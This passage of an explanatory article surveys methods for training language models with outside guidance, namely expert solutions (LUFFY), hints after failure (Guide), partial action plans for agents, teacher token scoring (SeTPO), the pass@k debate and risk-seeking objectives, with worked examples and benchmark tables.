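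The model mostly learned the parts of the expert's solution that it was already likely to write, because the size of the update is roughly proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the model's current probability of the expert's token. This makes the update tiny for unfamiliar tokens. To correct this, Yan and colleagues replace π in the objective with π/(π + 0.1), which multiplies the update by 0.1/(π + 0.1)² and so enlarges it when π is small.

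| Model's probability of the expert's token | Ordinary weight | Weight in LUFFY |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

The unfamiliar token now counts for slightly more than the token with a 50% probability, whereas before it counted for one twenty-fifth as much. Without this change, the model improved quickly at first but ended up no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses a related method, in which the model continues from the openings of solutions produced by a very different policy. It also reproduced LUFFY for comparison, and the constant of 0.1 again worked best out of three values.

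The table gives average scores for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Six maths tests | Three tests in other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on its own answers | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's solutions | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Yan and colleagues' headline gains of 6.4 points in maths and 6.2 in other subjects are relative to earlier models that other teams had trained on different data. Compared with reinforcement learning on the same problems, the gains are 4.6 points in maths and 0.5 in other subjects.

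The stronger evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model. On a set of hard problems, its reward collapsed to zero with ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily with LUFFY. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains more generally that a model trained only on its own answers can't learn reasoning patterns it never generates.

### Hints after failure

A complete solution from a stronger model isn't always available, and a hint may be enough. In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to turn human solutions into hints that suggest an approach without giving the solution away. In their method, Guide, the model being trained first tries each problem without help. It tries again with the hint in the prompt only if every answer fails.

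The model won't have hints when people use it, so the program has to raise the probability of the successful answer *without* the hint. It weights each token by

(new probability without the hint) / (old probability with the hint)

Suppose the model writes a key step with probability 0.5 when it sees the hint and 0.05 when it doesn't. The step then starts with a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, which corrects for the hint making the step ten times as common. When Nath and colleagues instead divided by the old probability without the hint, training became unstable. Training also broke down after about 50 training steps with PPO's clipping, because these ratios are so often small, so they removed the clipping.

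They also calculate how much one small update should improve the expected reward. If p is the chance of solving the problem without a hint and k is the group size, ordinary GRPO gives an improvement proportional to p², and hints add an amount proportional to (1 − p)ᵏ × p. With p = 0.001 and k = 16, the added term is nearly a thousand times as large as the first, assuming similar advantages. Both terms are zero if p is zero, so the model must have some chance of writing the solution unaided.

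On seven maths tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.0% when trained with Guide and 49.3% when trained with GRPO. With longer answers allowed, Guide's lead fell to 0.3 points for this model but was 3.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Part of a plan for agents

Many language models now work as agents that search the web, open pages and use software over many steps. People leave plenty of records of such actions, but the records seldom include the reasoning behind them. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance*, use the actions alone:

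1. The agent attempts a task several times without help.
2. If every attempt fails, the program adds the first few recorded actions to the prompt as a reference plan. The agent still has to reason and act for itself.
3. The program looks for the shortest plan that leads to a success by repeatedly halving the range. With eight recorded actions, it tests four, then two or six, and needs three rounds in all.
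4. The agent learns from helped and unhelped attempts together, with the same kind of reweighting as in Guide.

The search assumes that a longer plan never lowers the chance of success. Shorter plans are still preferable because longer ones move the agent's behaviour further from what it would do alone, which makes the weights vary more.

Before training, an agent with 4 billion parameters correctly answered 15.5% of questions on GAIA, a test for general assistants. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 25.2%, and action guidance raised it to 35.9%. On WebWalkerQA, which requires navigating websites, the agent scored 3.8% before training, 12.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 39.9% with action guidance. The GAIA percentages are based on only 103 questions, so a difference of a few points there means little.

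For an older model with 7 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the GAIA score from 22.3% to 11.7%, and action guidance brought it to 25.2%. Most of the 13.6-point advantage came from avoiding that drop. Adding 10% irrelevant actions to the records did no harm on GAIA, but adding 20% cut the 4-billion-parameter agent's score to 29.1%.

### A teacher that scores each token

All of these methods still give one reward per answer, and an answer can run to thousands of tokens. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answer and a stronger model assigns a probability to each token the student wrote. As in DAgger, the teacher responds to the situations that the student gets itself into. For each token, the program calculates

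d = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, d is 2.3 and the program discourages the token. If the student gave it 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.4, d is −1.4 and the program encourages it. The average of d over the student's choices is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from student to teacher.

Because the teacher can be wrong, *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines the teacher's scores with the task reward. Its method, SeTPO, trains small models to call software tools with the right arguments. For answers with a reward below a threshold, SeTPO replaces the GRPO advantage A with A − βd, where d comes from the teacher's scores and β sets the teacher's influence. Throughout training, the student also imitates complete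 demonstrations by the teacher.

They give a theoretical argument for using both kinds of imitation. Suppose q is the teacher's policy, and the student looks for the policy p that maximises

expected reward − a × KL(p, q) − b × KL(q, p)

If the student copied the teacher exactly, both penalties would be zero, and its score on the whole objective would equal the teacher's expected reward. The best policy must score at least as high. Since the penalties can only lower its score, its expected reward can't be below the teacher's. The last term also stops the student from dropping any of the teacher's behaviours completely. This assumes that the student can represent every possible policy, which is doubtful for a small model.

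The table shows accuracy on BFCL-v4, a test of tool use. The three students have 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 10.7% | 19.4% | 24.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 11.3% | 22.1% | 25.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 16.2% | 22.2% | 24.8% |
| SeTPO | 19.0% | 24.1% | 25.4% |

The teacher helped the weakest student most, and SeTPO had almost no advantage for the largest student. On API-Bank, a second test, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 63.8%, while its much larger teacher scored 62.5%.

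Gao and colleagues also found that a larger teacher wasn't always better. The smallest student generally learned most from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters. They suggest that a big gap in ability makes knowledge harder to transfer, but they trained their teachers with different methods, so size may not be the cause.

### Copied style and missing hints

Models that imitate a teacher copy its habits as well as its skill. Yan and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on R1's solutions became long-winded like R1, which made later reinforcement learning much slower. Fine-tuning, which they describe as rigid imitation, also explains the low scores in other subjects in their table. LUFFY mostly avoided this loss. Ji and colleagues saw a similar effect in their agent, which scored 29.2% on graduate-level science questions after fine-tuning on another agent's records, compared with 35.5% after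 reinforcement learning alone.

Copying style is sometimes useful, however. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 largely to make its reasoning readable. When Gao and colleagues removed the complete demonstrations from SeTPO, the student mostly stopped following the required format. The content of its tool calls still improved during training, but it was generally less accurate than with the demonstrations.

Hints have a different drawback, because a model can come to depend on them. In Nath and colleagues' experiments, giving hints on every problem led to an average score of 41.0%, more than 8 points below training without hints. They think that constant help kept the model from learning to reason by itself. Giving hints on problems where fewer than a quarter of the answers were correct worked almost as well as giving them where every answer was wrong. When Ji and colleagues removed the step that trains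 their agent to do without guidance what it had done with guidance, the agent scored 22.3% on GAIA, worse than with no guidance.

Teachers' scores also helped more when they were limited to the model's weaker answers. On BFCL-v4, SeTPO's smallest student reached 19.0% with this limit and 16.5% when the teacher scored every answer. In these experiments, help worked best when it depended on the model's failures, because it then decreased as the model improved.

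### New abilities or better odds?

Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning left almost no randomness in the model's choices after about 200 steps. This raises the question of whether such training teaches a model anything new or only makes it more consistent at what it could already do.

Researchers study this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the chance to 90% on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

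Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On the Minerva maths test, a 32-billion-parameter model's pass@128 was about 9 points higher before reinforcement learning than after. The starting models could already solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could, and the researchers conclude that the starting model limits what the trained model can solve.

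A model could reach some correct answers by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The starting model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems on an easier test, and for 5 of 6 on AIME. The samples are small, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

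Sampling more randomly from the trained model recovered only part of the loss. However, a model fine-tuned on solutions from a teacher, DeepSeek-R1, beat its starting model at every k. Outside knowledge could therefore expand the range of problems a model can solve when training on its own attempts did not.

Nath and colleagues counted a problem as a new ability if the model failed it in all 16 attempts before training and solved it in a single attempt afterwards. Models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters all gained some new abilities by this measure, but most of their improvement came from problems they had already solved at least once in 16 attempts before training. The result depends heavily on the number of attempts, because a problem with a 1% chance of success per attempt has an 85% chance of going unsolved in 16. Some of these "new" abilities would therefore have shown up before training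 in a larger sample.

In ProRL (2025), Liu and colleagues disagree with Yue and colleagues, arguing that reinforcement learning does expand what a model can do if it continues for long enough. For example, if a solution needs two steps and the model takes each one 1% of the time, the solution appears once in 10,000 attempts. Training on easier problems first could raise the probability of each step to 50%, and the solution would then appear once in four attempts. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake the starting model.

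The newest evidence comes from *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), which uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, gives teacher guidance on those, and then applies reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This shows that training which includes reinforcement learning need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve. But the new patterns of reasoning came from the teacher, so the result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' claim about models that learn only from their own answers.

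The evidence for that claim comes from fairly small open models and mostly short training runs, so it is weak evidence about the largest models. The claim also depends on what counts as an "ability". A correct answer that appears once in 256 attempts is useful if a checker can pick it out, as in programming. But for someone who reads only the first answer, a rise in the success rate from 1 in 256 to 1 in 2 is as good as a new ability.

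### Seeking the best answer instead of the best average

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, try to get a language model to explore a wider range of answers without a teacher. They argue that a pretrained model starts with most of its probability on a few kinds of answer, and that ordinary training fails to move it beyond them.

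Reinforcement learning can make a model's best answer less likely. Suppose a model gives the best answer (reward 1) 1% of the time, a decent answer (reward 0.6) 80% of the time and a worthless one (reward 0) otherwise. The average reward is 0.49, so the best and decent answers are both above average. But the decent one comes up 80 times as often and gets a much larger boost. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, a typical update lowers the chance of the best answer to 0.95%.

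Jiang and colleagues replace the average reward for each problem with

(1/β) × log(average of exp(βr))

When β is close to zero, this objective is the ordinary average reward. As β grows, it approaches the highest reward the model gets. With β = 8, the same update raises the chance of the best answer to 1.04%. In the paper's test with 100 actions, a policy that started near an action with a reward of 0.6 stayed there under the ordinary objective, but found the action with a reward of 1.0 when β was at least 4.

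"Risk" here means a spread of rewards, as in Oh and colleagues' StarCraft agents, not danger. In García and Fernández's classification, this method changes both the objective and the exploration. A policy that always earns 0.6 has a better average than one that earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, but with β = 2 the second policy scores higher, at 0.72. With the same β and rewards of 0 and 1, a small improvement on a problem that the model never solves counts e² = 7.4 times as much as the same improvement on one that it nearly always solves.

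In GRPO, only the advantage formula changes. If one of 16 answers is correct and β = 2, the correct answer's advantage is 2.14, compared with 0.94 under the ordinary objective without division by the standard deviation. If 15 are correct, the penalty for the one wrong answer falls from 0.94 to 0.43.

Across five models, the risk-seeking version raised pass@32 by about 4 points over GRPO. Pass@1 stayed about the same or rose by around 2 points. A β of 2 gave the best balance, while higher values slowed the rise in reward during training. For three models, the starting model did better than GRPO beyond 256 attempts but worse than the risk-seeking version. For the other two, the starting model outperformed both. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy was too far from where those two models started.

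The new formula also gives no training signal when all 16 answers fail, because every advantage is still zero. The model then needs a hint, a solution or many more attempts.
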